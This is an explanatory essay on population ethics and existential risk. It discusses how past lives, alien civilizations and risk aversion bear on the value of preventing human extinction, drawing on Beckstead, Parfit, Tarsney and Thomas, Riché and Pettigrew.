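# Ancient Egypt, alien civilizations and the size of the universe in judging existential-risk reduction

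## Why might ancient Egypt or distant aliens matter to preventing extinction?

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. It bears on how much effort should go into preventing an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or another event that permanently and drastically reduces what the future could hold. Such a catastrophe would largely determine how many people ever live, so judging how bad it would be depends partly on a theory of what additional lives are worth. On some theories, that worth depends on lives nobody can now affect, such as those of ancient Egyptians, prehistoric animals or aliens in unreachable galaxies.

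The philosopher Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, used a story to illustrate how the value of preventing extinction might depend on past or distant lives. World leaders commission a cost-benefit analysis of an asteroid deflection system and decide, mainly for the sake of future generations, that it is well worth the money. Scientists then discover that other people planted life on Earth. These people now live in an inaccessible region of spacetime, and in the past there were a great many of them, with wonderful lives. The leaders decide that, since the universe has already had so much value in it, the system is much less important than they had thought. In a companion case, scientists discover instead that the universe is infinite and that many flourishing civilizations exist some 10^1000 light years away, and almost certainly always will.

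Neither discovery changes the asteroid, the price of the system or the people it would protect. Beckstead thinks the leaders reason badly. Their original reasons for wanting the system help show where they might have gone wrong.

### The argument from the size of the future

Longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, often start from how much future there could be. Beckstead's estimate is meant to be low. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and he gives humanity or its descendants at least a 1 percent chance of lasting that long. Some stars will burn for as much as 100 trillion years. If our descendants survive the first billion years, he gives them at least a 1 percent chance of settling other stars and lasting the full 100 trillion. Multiplying the two 1 percent chances by 100 trillion years gives 10 billion expected years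 of civilization.

If future centuries go, on average, about as well as the last one, the expected future is worth 100 million times as much as the past hundred years. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million then adds 10,000 expected years, or the value of a hundred such centuries. Making the present century go twice as well for the whole world would add the value of one century.

The probabilities here are judgements about reasonable betting odds, and a sceptic may want them lower. But even if the expected length of the future were cut tenfold, reducing the risk would still be worth ten times as much as the alternative. The moral assumptions deserve more attention. Beckstead assumes that a good century adds the same value whenever it occurs, and that a one-in-a-million chance of a benefit is worth a millionth of the benefit. He also assumes that each further good century adds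 as much as the one before, however many there have been.

An example from Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, shows how much depends on that last assumption. Ten billion people exist, all with a lifetime welfare of 1. We can either raise all of them to 2, or leave them as they are and create some number of new people with a welfare of 1.5. If we care about total welfare, raising the existing people adds 10 billion units. Creating new people does better once there are more than about 6.7 billion of them, and its advantage grows without limit as more are added. If we care about average welfare, raising the existing people brings the average to 2, while no number of new people can bring it even to 1.5. Someone who cares about the average in this way can therefore accept everything Beckstead says about stars and still not be moved by the size of the future.

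### Adding, averaging and diminishing value

On an additive view, a world's value is the sum of what each life contributes independently. If *n* people ever live, with lifetime welfare levels *w*₁ to *wₙ*, the value of the world is

V = f(*w*₁) + f(*w*₂) + … + f(*wₙ*)

where f converts a person's welfare into a contribution to the world. Total utilitarianism takes welfare at face value, so that f(*w*) = *w*. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount *c*, the critical level, so that f(*w*) = *w* − *c* and a new life makes the world better only if its welfare exceeds *c*. Prioritarians bend f so that a gain to a badly off person counts for more than an equal gain to someone well off.

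All of these views satisfy separability, the principle that lives existing whatever we choose do not affect which option is better. Let X and Y be the populations we are choosing between, and let Z be the background population, the lives that exist at the same welfare levels either way. Separability then requires that

X + Z is better than Y + Z exactly when X is better than Y.

We can cross Z off both sides. For an additive view this is ordinary algebra, since Z contributes the same sum to each.

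Average utilitarianism values a world by the average lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives in it:

V = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *wₙ*) / *n*

Z does not cancel in the average, because the background population counts in the denominator along with everyone else. People are drawn to averaging partly because it avoids what Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. Total utilitarianism implies that, for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better.

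On a diminishing-value view, extra good lives add less value the more there already are. A simple version takes the total welfare and passes it through a function g whose curve gets flatter:

V = g(*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *wₙ*)

Beckstead distinguishes versions in which g rises without limit, like a square root, from "capped" versions in which it approaches a ceiling. Related but more complex views make value depend on both average wellbeing and the number of lives. The survey article *Population Ethics* calls these variable value theories. They approximate the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones.

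The world leaders' reasoning is correct if the value of the world is the square root of its total welfare. Suppose the world so far contains 100 units of welfare, and the future they hope to protect contains 300. Protecting that future raises the value of the world from 10 to 20. If the unreachable civilization brings the existing total up to 10,000, protecting the same future raises the value only from 100 to about 101.5, so the future has lost most of its worth.

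Such views have some intuitive appeal. Suppose one civilization has lasted a billion years and another has lasted 100 trillion, and each can gain a billion more. Beckstead agrees that the extension seems much more important for the first, as diminishing value would lead us to expect. But he suspects that this intuition comes from a known bias, in which people judge a benefit by its proportion of the total rather than its absolute size. In an experiment by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, participants preferred saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 to saving 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. The suspicion is reasonable, but as Beckstead grants, more tests would be needed to show that the same bias affects how people think about trillions of years.

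### The Egyptology objection

Philosophers first raised the problem of irrelevant lives as an objection to average utilitarianism, which implies that whether a birth makes the world better can depend on how well people lived in the past. Suppose a couple could have a child whose lifetime welfare would be 6 and whose existence would affect nobody else. If a hundred people have lived before, with an average welfare of 5, the birth raises the average to about 5.01 and, on this view, makes the world better. If their average was 7, the same birth lowers it to about 6.99 and makes the world worse.

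The objection goes back to 1981, when McMahan, in *Problems of Population Theory*, complained that on this view the case for having a child now depends on how well off people were in the Stone Age. It also depends on how many of them there were. McMahan compared different ways of taking the average with an example in which 10,000 people exist at welfare 1, and we may add either 100,000 people at 5 or 1,000 people at 50. If we average over only the living, adding the smaller, happier group gives the higher average, 5.45 rather than 4.64. If we also include a million past people at welfare 1, adding the larger group gives the higher average, 1.36 rather than 1.05.

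In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) moved the example to Egypt and gave the objection its name. The better the lives of the ancient Egyptians were, the more likely it is that a birth today lowers the all-time average quality of life and so counts as bad. But Parfit wrote that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children."

Saving humanity from extinction resembles the couple's choice, repeated billions of times. Suppose future people would have an average welfare of 6. On the average view, their existence improves the world if everyone so far has averaged 5, but makes it worse if everyone so far has averaged 7. In the second case, an asteroid that painlessly prevented their existence would in that respect make the world better. Uncertainty about the past welfare of humans or animals therefore makes it less certain, on this view, that preventing extinction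 is good.

Parfit considered leaving the dead out of the average. If we average over only those who are alive after we act, we can improve the world by killing everyone except the happiest. Averaging over present and future people avoids that result but leads to another that he also found absurd. He imagined a future in which all nations flourish for centuries and the French flourish most, and compared it with one in which a disease sterilizes nearly everyone outside France. In the second future, the French are slightly worse off for the loss of their neighbours, but the average is higher, so that future counts as better.

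More recently, Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, proposed avoiding the objection by averaging the lifetime welfare of people born in the same period, such as a year, and then adding up the averages. Under this view, a child born today is compared only with its contemporaries, so the ancient Egyptians no longer affect the comparison. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, replied that the objection still applies in substance. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would have to take account of the Egyptians alive at the time, across an ocean she could not cross. We would have to take account of present-day fish and of aliens in distant galaxies.

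They also found that Grill's sum can rise when everyone is worse off. Suppose two people with welfare 21 and 31 are born in one period, and a third with welfare 11 in the next. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If the person with welfare 21 is instead born in the later period and everyone loses one unit of welfare, the averages become 30 and 15, and the sum rises to 45. This is a serious drawback of keeping averages, since the same people exist in both cases.

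The simplest way to escape every case of this kind is to accept separability in all cases. Together with a few standard assumptions (for instance, that identities don't matter and that all outcomes can be compared), this leads to an additive view. But Tarsney and colleagues do not claim that the Egyptology objection forces anyone to go that far. An egalitarian might care about inequality between people who trade with each other or belong to the same political community. On such a view, the welfare of a child's neighbours can affect whether its birth is good, which is at least not silly. It seems silly, though, for the same to be true of strangers with whom the child has no morally significant relation, such as the distant aliens in Beckstead's story.

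### Period Independence and the leaders' mistake

Beckstead's principle, Period Independence, is looser than full separability. It holds that, by and large, how well history goes depends on how well each period goes, and that the amount a period adds does not depend on what happens in other periods. Earlier periods can still affect later ones. Ancient Egypt may have shaped the modern world in countless ways, and those effects count. But once we know how well the present period goes, we do not need to know about Egypt to judge how much the present adds. The principle also allows equality or variety to matter within a period, which may be as long as ten thousand years.

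His case against the leaders starts from intuition. He reports that many people think the discovery could not make the deflection system less important, while some think it could, since humanity would no longer be the only intelligent life. Very few would say that it makes the system much, much less important, yet a capped view can easily imply that it does. This is an informal report of reactions, so it will carry little weight with someone who doesn't share them.

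Beckstead adds that it would be awkward if the value of our future depended on how much good there is elsewhere, because altruists would then have reason to spend serious money on cosmology before deciding what else to fund. Ordinary duties would also change. Many people believe that we may give our own interests some extra weight against the general good. On a capped view, the good we can do for others counts for less in a larger universe, while our own interests count just as much. Ignoring the poor could then be wrong in a small universe but permissible in a large one.

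Some philosophers argue that human extinction would be only a small loss from an impersonal point of view, because there are probably a great many aliens somewhere and extra lives add almost nothing once there are enough. Beckstead answers that this claim about extra lives is less secure than the belief it is supposed to overturn, that future generations matter a great deal. He sets aside a different argument, on which aliens would take over the resources we left behind and build an equally good future with them. If that were true, extinction would be a smaller loss on an additive view too, because our survival would affect what the aliens do. He saw no reason to think any aliens were close enough to do this.

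The asteroid case alone cannot settle the matter. When the leaders call the system "much less important", they could mean that it adds less value in absolute terms, or that it is now worth less relative to the other things they could buy. The first doesn't imply the second, because a flattening value curve also reduces the value of those other things. Tarsney and Thomas have since shown that many non-additive views agree with additive ones when the background population is large enough, so the leaders' practical conclusion may be wrong even if their theory of value is right.

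### Value and risk

Unaffected lives can affect our judgments through our attitudes to risk as well as through how we value outcomes. They can therefore matter even to someone who adds up lives in the ordinary way. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson distinguishes separability for outcomes, which concerns complete histories of the world, from separability for options, which also covers choices whose results are uncertain.

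A risk-averse total utilitarian might rank gambles by the expected square root of the world's total welfare. Suppose she can choose between 30 units of welfare for certain and an even chance of 100 units or nothing. If the world contains no other welfare, the certain option scores about 5.5 and the gamble scores 5, so she should take the certain option. But if aliens in a distant galaxy have 10,000 units whatever she does, the certain option scores about 100.15 and the gamble about 100.25, so she should gamble. The aliens' welfare changes which risks are worth taking, even though she values each life the same as before and would still choose the larger total between any two certain outcomes.

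The diminishing-value view also used a square root, and it does resemble risk aversion. As Beckstead points out, someone who thinks total welfare has diminishing value ranks outcomes that are certain just as a total utilitarian does, and the two disagree most clearly under risk. But on the diminishing-value view, the curve means that the ten-billionth happy life is worth less than the first, whereas under risk aversion every life is worth the same and the curve describes how much risk to accept in pursuing them.

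This matters for extinction because almost anything we do to prevent it is a gamble. An asteroid deflection system will probably never be needed, and the money could have gone to people it would almost certainly have helped. Adding up lives therefore does not by itself make the Egyptians and the aliens irrelevant to the decision. Wilkinson even uses the premise that they should be irrelevant to give an argument for fanaticism, the claim that any sure good is worse than a tiny chance of some sufficiently large good.

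## How do past lives and distant civilizations change the value of survival?

Under average utilitarianism, a vast population that we cannot affect reduces the value of survival, but it usually reduces the value of the alternatives even more. Once they account for realistic population sizes, average utilitarians have strong reasons to care about how many people live in the future, which seemed irrelevant under their theory.

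Carl Shulman sketched the reason in a 2014 blog post, which Tarsney and Thomas credit as a forerunner of their own argument. Suppose that *p* lives are beyond our reach, and that we can create *n* new lives whose average welfare is higher by *w*. The average over everyone then rises by

*wn* / (*n* + *p*)

Suppose *p* is a million and *w* is 1. A thousand new lives raise the average by about 0.001 and two thousand raise it by about 0.002, so doubling the number of lives almost doubles the gain. But a million new lives raise it by 0.5, two million raise it by only 0.67, and no number can raise it by more than 1. The value of extra lives therefore diminishes sharply only when their number approaches the number of unreachable lives.

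### When averages behave like sums

Tarsney and Thomas prove a more general result. Take a background population of size *Z* with average welfare *c*, and add some group of people X. The average over everyone is then

*c* + [sum of (welfare − *c*) over everyone in X] / (size of X + *Z*)

The sum in square brackets is the value that critical-level utilitarianism gives to *X* when the critical level is *c*. If two groups differ in size, their denominators differ a little, but when *Z* is large enough the difference is negligible and the group with the larger sum ranks higher. An average utilitarian with a large enough background population will therefore rank options as an additive view does, with the background's average welfare as the critical level.

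The size of the background population needed to reverse the average view's ranking depends on the options. In the earlier choice between raising ten billion people from welfare 1 to 2 and creating new people at 1.5, the average view always favoured the first. Tarsney and Thomas add a background of 10^13 lives at welfare 0 and suppose that we could create 10^32 new people. With this background, helping the existing people raises the average from about 0.001 to 0.002, while creating the new ones raises it to almost 1.5. With that many new people, a background of only 3.4 billion lives at welfare 0 would reverse the ranking.

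The variable value theories converge on the same critical-level view. Tarsney and Thomas cannot say how large the background population must be for this to happen, because whatever size we pick, some such theory can closely match the total view up to that size. Many egalitarian views converge on prioritarian ones. One exception ranks everyone from worst off to best off and gives each successive person exponentially less weight. With a large background population, this view can imply that adding one excellent life, just below the best existing ones, makes the world so much worse that no number of even better lives could make up for it.

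Views on which welfare adds less value as the total grows vary more in how existing welfare affects the comparison. If value is the square root of total welfare and the world is otherwise empty, adding 100 units is only ten times as good as adding one. If the world already contains 10,000 units, it is almost a hundred times as good, because the curve is nearly straight over so short a stretch. If each successive unit is instead worth half as much as the one before, adding 100 units is about twice as good as adding one, whether the world already contains nothing or 10,000 units. A large existing total raises the relative value of the larger addition only if the curve straightens out as the total grows.

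Convergence also removes part of the appeal of averaging. Suppose the background consists of 10^20 lives at welfare 0, and we can add either ten billion people at welfare 100 or ten trillion at welfare 1. The larger group has ten times the total welfare, so it raises the overall average more. An average utilitarian who hoped to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion should therefore prefer adding the lives barely worth living to this background. Tarsney and Thomas find this nearly as counterintuitive as the original conclusion.

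### The price of a smaller risk

Since we can usually only make an existential catastrophe less likely, Tarsney and Thomas ask how much welfare the present generation should give up for a small reduction in its probability. Let *C* be the size of the present generation, *F* the size of the future population that exists only if we avoid catastrophe, and *Z* the size of the background. Their average welfare levels are *w*, *f* and *z*, and the probability of catastrophe is *q*. For someone who maximizes expected average welfare, the exchange rate is

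*F*[(*f* − *w*)*C* + (*f* − *z*)*Z*] / (*C*[*C* + *Z* + *qF*])

A rate of 2 means that lowering the probability by 0.01 is worth a loss of 0.02 units of welfare for each person alive.

Their example has 10^10 present people with welfare 1 and 10^17 future people with welfare 2. The background lives have an average welfare of 0, and the probability of catastrophe is one half. The last column below converts the exchange rate into the value of a one-in-a-million reduction in that probability.

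| Background lives | Exchange rate | Worth of the reduction, as a share of the present generation's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 2 | 0.0002% |
| 10^13 | about 4,000 | 0.4% |
| 10^20 | about 20 million | 2,000% |

An additive view with a critical level of 0 gives a rate of 20 million in every row. With 10^20 background lives, the average view's rate has risen to match it.

With no background, the rate is roughly (*f* − *w*)/*q*. It doesn't depend on the size of the future, and survival is worth a sacrifice only if future people will be better off than we are. When the background is much larger than the present generation but much smaller than the future, the rate is roughly (*Z*/*C*)(*f* − *z*)/*q*. Survival can then matter a great deal, but making the future ten times larger would change almost nothing, because 10^17 people are already enough to raise the average to nearly 2. The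 rate grows in proportion to the number of future people only when the background is much larger than the future, in which case it becomes (*F*/*C*)(*f* − *z*).

In the first two cases, the rate depends on the assumed probability of catastrophe. If humanity survives, present people are such a tiny part of the total that their welfare hardly affects the average. Almost all the expected value of helping them comes from the possibility that catastrophe strikes anyway, so the help is worth less when catastrophe is less likely. If the probability were 1 percent instead of 50, the same formula would give a rate of about 100 with no background lives and about 200,000 with 10^13. Someone who thinks catastrophe is less likely than 50 percent should therefore give survival more weight, relative to present welfare, than the table suggests.

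### Counting the lives we cannot affect

About 10^11 humans have ever lived, roughly ten times as many as are alive now. Far more animals have lived. Tarsney and Thomas suppose that at least 10^11 wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs went extinct 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. That gives 6.6 × 10^17 past mammals. The same calculation for vertebrates, with 10^13 alive at any time over 500 million years, gives 5 × 10^20.

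The death rate is deliberately low. Because most wild animals die young, *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* uses rates ten times higher for mammals and a hundred times higher for vertebrates, which brings the totals to 6.6 × 10^18 for mammals and 5 × 10^22 for vertebrates.

Some readers will doubt that a mouse should count as much as a person in the average. If we treat all past mammals as mice and give each a fiftieth of the weight of a human, as the philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested for mice, they count as much as about 10^16 humans. A harsher discount weights them by both lifespan and the number of neurons in the cortex, where humans have about 2,875 times as many as mice. That leaves about 10^13, the figure in the middle row of the table, which is still a thousand times the present human population. For the background population to be of the same order as the present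 generation, an average utilitarian would have to exclude nearly all animals and most past humans, or limit her concern to the part of the universe we can still affect.

The future population of 10^17 comes from assuming that ten billion people are alive at any time, each living for a century, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in about a billion years. Nick Bostrom estimates that there could be 10^52 lives of a hundred years each if humanity settled other galaxies and ran digital minds. Past animals would then be a tiny minority. With 10^52 future lives and 10^20 background lives, the formula gives a rate of about 4 × 10^10, which is very large but far below the additive view's 2 × 10^42.

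A larger background population would have to come from elsewhere in the universe. We could ever reach only about 20 billion galaxies, out of about 400 billion in the observable universe. Measurements of the curvature of space imply that the whole universe is at least 7.7 times as large as the observable part, and so at least 154 times as large as the reachable part. If life or spacefaring civilizations arise independently in many places, at least 99 percent of them should be out of reach, and their populations would probably outnumber our descendants, however many we might have. But nobody has detected life beyond the Earth, and Tarsney and Thomas rightly put much less confidence in this argument than in their count of mammals.

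### When survival lowers the average

The table is based on an average welfare of zero for background lives, which is a reasonable guess if most of them belonged to small animals that died soon after birth. The average may well have been negative, which would raise the value of survival further. But an average of −1 would have the unwelcome implication that a future of people with welfare −0.5 would make the world better, even though none of them had a life worth living.

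If most background lives belong to advanced civilizations, we have little idea how good those lives are. Suppose there are 10^20 background lives with an average welfare of 3 instead of 0. Our future people, with a welfare of 2, would then lower the average, and the exchange rate would become about −10 million. An average utilitarian should be willing to make large sacrifices to cause the catastrophe, even though everyone it prevented from existing would have had twice our welfare. With 10^13 background lives at welfare 3, the rate would be about −2,000.

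### Why small universes dominate

Suppose that, instead of knowing the size of the background, we think it equally likely to be 10^13 or 10^20, with an average welfare of 0 either way. Tarsney and Thomas don't work through this case, but their formulas give an exchange rate of about 4,005. That is far below the midpoint of the two rates for known sizes, 4,000 and 20 million.

In the smaller universe, raising everyone in the present generation by one unit increases the expected average by about 0.0005. In the larger one, the same help increases it by about 0.0000000001, five million times less. Survival also raises the average much less in the larger universe, by 0.002 instead of 2. Both numbers from the larger universe add almost nothing to those from the smaller one, so the answer is almost the same as if we were certain that the universe was small. Even with 99.9 percent confidence in the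 larger universe, the rate rises only to about 8,000.

This weakens the appeal to aliens considerably. An average utilitarian who maximizes expected value must be almost certain that distant civilizations exist to get a rate of 20 million, so it isn't enough that they probably do. The count of past animals is more useful to her because it sets a minimum for the size of the background population.

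*Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* gives a more extreme example. If there is a 1 percent chance that the universe will only ever contain 10^20 subjects, and a 99 percent chance that it will contain 10^50, a given improvement in someone's welfare matters about 10^28 times more in expectation than if the larger number were certain. Now suppose you give a probability of one in a billion to the smallest possible universe, in which only you exist, and otherwise believe there are 10^18 subjects. You can have one unit of welfare for yourself, or give a thousand units to each of a thousand other people. Helping them raises the expected average by about 10^−12, while helping yourself raises it by about 10^−9, so under average utilitarianism you should help yourself.

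One could reject expected averages and rank gambles by expected total welfare divided by expected population. On that rule, the even split between backgrounds of 10^13 and 10^20 gives a rate of about 20 million, since the larger background now dominates. But the rule sometimes favours a gamble that gives a lower average whatever happens, and it is hard to see why someone who cares about averages should accept that. Suppose two gambles depend on the same fair coin. On heads, the first gives one person at welfare 10 and the second gives nine people at 11. On tails, the first gives nine people at 20 and the second gives one person at 21. The second gamble has the higher average either way, yet the rule scores the first at 19 and the second at 12.

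### Relative importance and absolute stakes

A large background population can make survival more important relative to helping the present generation, while making both matter less. In the example with 10^13 background lives, survival raises the all-time average by about 2. With 10^20, it raises the average by only 0.002, but the effect of helping present people shrinks by a much larger factor, so survival becomes more important by comparison.

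Someone who cares only about the average can ignore the loss, since the value of every option shrinks and only their ranking matters. But, as with Beckstead's capped view, people who weigh the average against their own interests or promises at a fixed rate have reason to stop worrying about the average in a large universe. If they instead set aside a share of their money for each of their moral concerns, the average view's share would go to whatever raised the average most, which in a large universe may well be preventing extinction.

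### If others would take our place

So far, we have assumed that our survival or extinction doesn't affect alien civilizations. If aliens would take over the resources we left behind, a possibility Beckstead set aside, our extinction would be a smaller loss even to a total utilitarian.

In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written debate that Tremlett (2025) hosted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Maxime Riché hypothesized that other civilizations would claim most of the resources we left behind and produce about as much value with them as we would. He estimates that they would recover 84 percent or more of what our descendants would have used, or 64 percent on more conservative assumptions. If they recovered 84 percent and used it nine-tenths as well as we would, our extinction would lose only about a quarter of the value we usually take to be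 at stake.

The estimate depends heavily on evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for, including what similar agents elsewhere will do. If the universe is large enough to contain exact copies of us, our choice is evidence about theirs. Universes in which civilizations are common contain more of these copies, so they get more weight in the decision, and in those universes another civilization is likely to take the resources. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of our own act, which are greatest where we have no neighbours. Riché accepts that his first hypothesis may be largely wrong under that theory. He also took the 84 percent from a graph of an earlier simulation, so it is only a rough indication of what follows from that model.

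A replacement for humanity might also come from Earth, which would matter on either decision theory. If another species developed technology within the next billion years, human extinction might only delay the settlement of space. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at the Global Priorities Institute, thought this unlikely because evolution does not seem to converge on cultures that accumulate technology over generations.

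Riché concludes that preventing extinction may be 75 to 90 percent less valuable than longtermists suppose, and that they should put more weight on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue good goals. Suppose a future with aligned AI is worth 1, a future run by misaligned AI is worth 0, and each is equally likely if we survive. Survival then has an expected value of 0.5. If nobody would replace us, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds 0.005. If aliens would recover three-quarters of the value lost to our extinction, it adds only 0.00125. But raising the chance of alignment by one percentage point, given that we survive, adds 0.01 whether or not aliens would replace us. A misaligned AI that spread through space would be worse than extinction, since it would take resources that others might have used well.

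Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, objected in Tremlett's symposium that he has some control over what humans do in the future but none over what aliens do. Riché answered that his second hypothesis concerns how much value we should expect each civilization to produce, not who can influence it. That is fair, but if we can make our future much better than average, we should expect more value from our civilization than from one picked at random. The philosopher Will MacAskill similarly doubted that we could treat our civilization as wholly typical while also believing that we could make its future much better or worse.

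MacAskill also thought the argument could reduce the value of preventing extinction by at most a factor of ten. For a total utilitarian choosing between survival and present welfare, that would lower the exchange rate in the earlier example from 20 million to 2 million, and survival would still be worth far more. The reduction matters more in a choice between preventing extinction and aligning AI. Both affect the same vast future, so a factor of four or ten could easily determine which should come first.

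## Does risk aversion count against preventing extinction once the rest of the universe is included?

Preventing extinction keeps both very good and very bad futures possible. Someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes might therefore prefer that humanity die out, even if she adds up lives in the ordinary way and thinks a good future much more likely. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, worked out how this could happen. He meant it as a challenge to longtermism, not as advice. In the abstract of the 2024 version in *The Monist*, he writes, "I remain agnostic on the conclusion we should draw."

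### Survival as a gamble

Pettigrew imagines a donor who can keep her money or give it to one of two charities. The Happy Future Fund makes extinction less likely, while the Quiet End Foundation works towards a painless end to humanity. He measures value as total human pleasure minus total pain, in units of one year of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure. In both of the long futures below, humanity lasts a billion years with ten billion people alive at any time.

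| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00000003 |
| Middling | 10^11 | about 99% | 0.985 |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 0.015 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00000015 |

A donation to the Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and raises the other three probabilities in proportion. Because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, the donation adds about a billion units of expected value. If the same money could save a hundred young children from a fatal illness, it would add only about 7,000 years of life.

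The last column comes from risk-weighted expected utility, the decision theory of the philosopher Lara Buchak. Ordinary expected utility multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. Buchak's theory multiplies it by

R(probability of doing at least this well) − R(probability of doing better)

where R is a function that describes the chooser's attitude to risk. If R(*p*) = *p*, the weights are just the probabilities. The table uses R(*p*) = *p*^1.5, which shifts weight from better outcomes to worse ones. Someone with this attitude thinks an even chance of 100 units or nothing is worth about 35 units for certain, so she is cautious but hardly paranoid.

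Her caution still greatly changes the weights of the long futures. The happy one is the best possible outcome, so its weight falls to about a three-hundredth of its probability. The miserable one's weight rises to one and a half times its probability. The miserable future now counts for nearly five times as much as the happy one, even though it is a hundred times less likely. A donation to the Happy Future Fund raises the happy future's weight by about 0.0015 percent and the miserable future's by about 0.001 percent. But because the miserable future already has so much more weight, the donation makes things worse overall, by about 9 million units on these numbers. Pettigrew finds that anyone with an exponent above 1.5 should give to the Quiet End Foundation.

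Changing the initial probability of extinction doesn't help the case for the Happy Future Fund, but changing the values of the outcomes can. If art, science and other achievements made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good, without making the miserable one worse, someone with an exponent of 1.5 would prefer the fund. With an exponent of 1.6, the happy future would have to be about eight times as good.

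Pettigrew also has an argument aimed at donors who are not risk-averse themselves. He imagines eight climbers roped together on a dangerous slope, whose leader must decide whether to continue up but cannot consult the others. Five would want to continue and three would want to turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because a choice that might seriously harm people should give extra weight to the more risk-averse among them. Most people are risk-averse, and he expects future people to be as well. If he is right, even a risk-neutral donor may have to choose as a risk-averse person would.

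### Objections to hastening extinction

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain the climbing case differently. The leader should turn back because she should not expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if the surgeon doesn't know the patient's general attitude to risk.

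They also doubt that people's attitudes to risk tell us what is good for them. Suppose one policy gives Ann a small benefit for certain and Bob a 1 percent chance of a large one. Another gives Ann a 98 percent chance of the small benefit, a 1 percent chance of the large one and a 1 percent chance of nothing, and gives Bob a 2 percent chance of the small benefit. Buchak's theory allows both to prefer the first policy. But we can arrange the chances so that the two policies are equally likely to produce each pattern of benefits and differ only in who gets what. An impartial policymaker would seem to have no reason to prefer either. If so, the first policy cannot be better for both Ann and Bob, even if both prefer it.

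Deferring to future people's attitudes to risk raises a further problem, since our choices affect who those people are. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine that you could have a child in your twenties who would be equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. If you waited until your thirties, you would have a different child, who would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. The cautious child's attitude would favour having waited, while the other child's would favour the gamble you turned down. Deferring to the attitude of the child you have therefore implies that you should have made the other choice, whichever one you made.

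These objections don't affect a donor who is risk-averse on her own account. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply, more practically, that if she fears a long miserable future, she can work against its possible causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. Reducing the chance of that future by a given amount does more good if it is replaced by a better future than by extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully. Too many people want children for extinction to be voluntary, and the violent ways of causing it, such as a great war or reckless development of AI, would also make a miserable future more likely.

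I find no comparable reason here for the donor to fund extinction prevention, though. She could give to neither charity. Pettigrew did consider the case where both charities also improve the odds of a good future. With an exponent of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund soon comes out ahead, but with 1.7 it does so only once the likelihood of the happy future relative to the miserable one has risen nearly tenfold.

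### Concave utility in a large universe

The analysis so far ignores everyone outside humanity's future. Whether those other lives matter to the decision depends on the donor's kind of risk aversion. With concave utility, a flattening curve like the square root used earlier, the amount of value already in the universe affects the decision.

Suppose a donor maximizes the expected value of

u(*v*) = *v* / (*v* + 100)

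where *v* is the total value in the universe. She can add 10 units for certain or take a 1 percent chance of adding 2,000. In an otherwise empty universe, the certain option scores about 0.091 and the gamble about 0.0095, so she takes the 10 units, although the gamble has twice the expected value. If the universe already contains 100,000 units, the certain option raises her score by about 0.0000001 and the gamble by about 0.0000002, so she should gamble. Her preference changes once the background exceeds 1,880 units.

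This utility function is also bounded, because it never rises above 1. In an empty universe, the donor should give up a certain 10 units only if her chance of winning the prize is better than 1 in 11, however large the prize. With a background of 100,000, she should accept a chance as low as about 1 in 10,000 if the prize is large enough. A large background makes someone with a bounded view much more willing to take long shots, but it doesn't make her indifferent to risk. If the future at stake is itself far larger than the background, she will still care very little whether it contains 10^40 lives or 10^52.

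Exponential utility is an exception. If u(*v*) = −e^(−*av*), adding a background of *B* multiplies every outcome's utility by the same number, e^(−*aB*), so the ranking of the options stays the same. Uncertainty about *B* usually makes no difference either, so long as *B* is independent of what we do, because it multiplies every option's expected utility by the average of e^(−*aB*). But if very bad backgrounds are likely enough, that average is infinite. Every option then has an expected utility of minus infinity, and the theory cannot rank them.

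### Risk weights and an uncertain background

Pettigrew's donor has a different kind of risk aversion. She values each unit of welfare equally but adjusts the weights on the possible outcomes. Since the weights always sum to 1, a background of known size adds the same amount to every option, which, as Pettigrew points out, doesn't affect his argument. If we knew exactly how well the ancient Egyptians and all the aliens had fared, she could ignore them.

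Uncertainty about them, however, can change which outcomes are best and worst. In an example from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, there is a 30 percent chance that all civilizations become dystopias, worth −100 each, and a 70 percent chance that they all become utopias, worth 100 each. An extinct planet is worth 0. If R(*p*) = *p*², a civilization on a single planet scores −2, so extinction is better.

Now suppose there is a second inhabited planet that we can't affect. If we survive, the two planets together score −4, and if we die out they score −2, so extinction is still better. But this is because both planets are bound to share the same fate. If each instead has an independent 70 percent chance of becoming a utopia, the score is about 13.6 if we survive and still −2 if we die out, so the same risk-averse person should now want us to survive. A dystopia here no longer guarantees the worst outcome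 for the universe, since the other planet might be a utopia.

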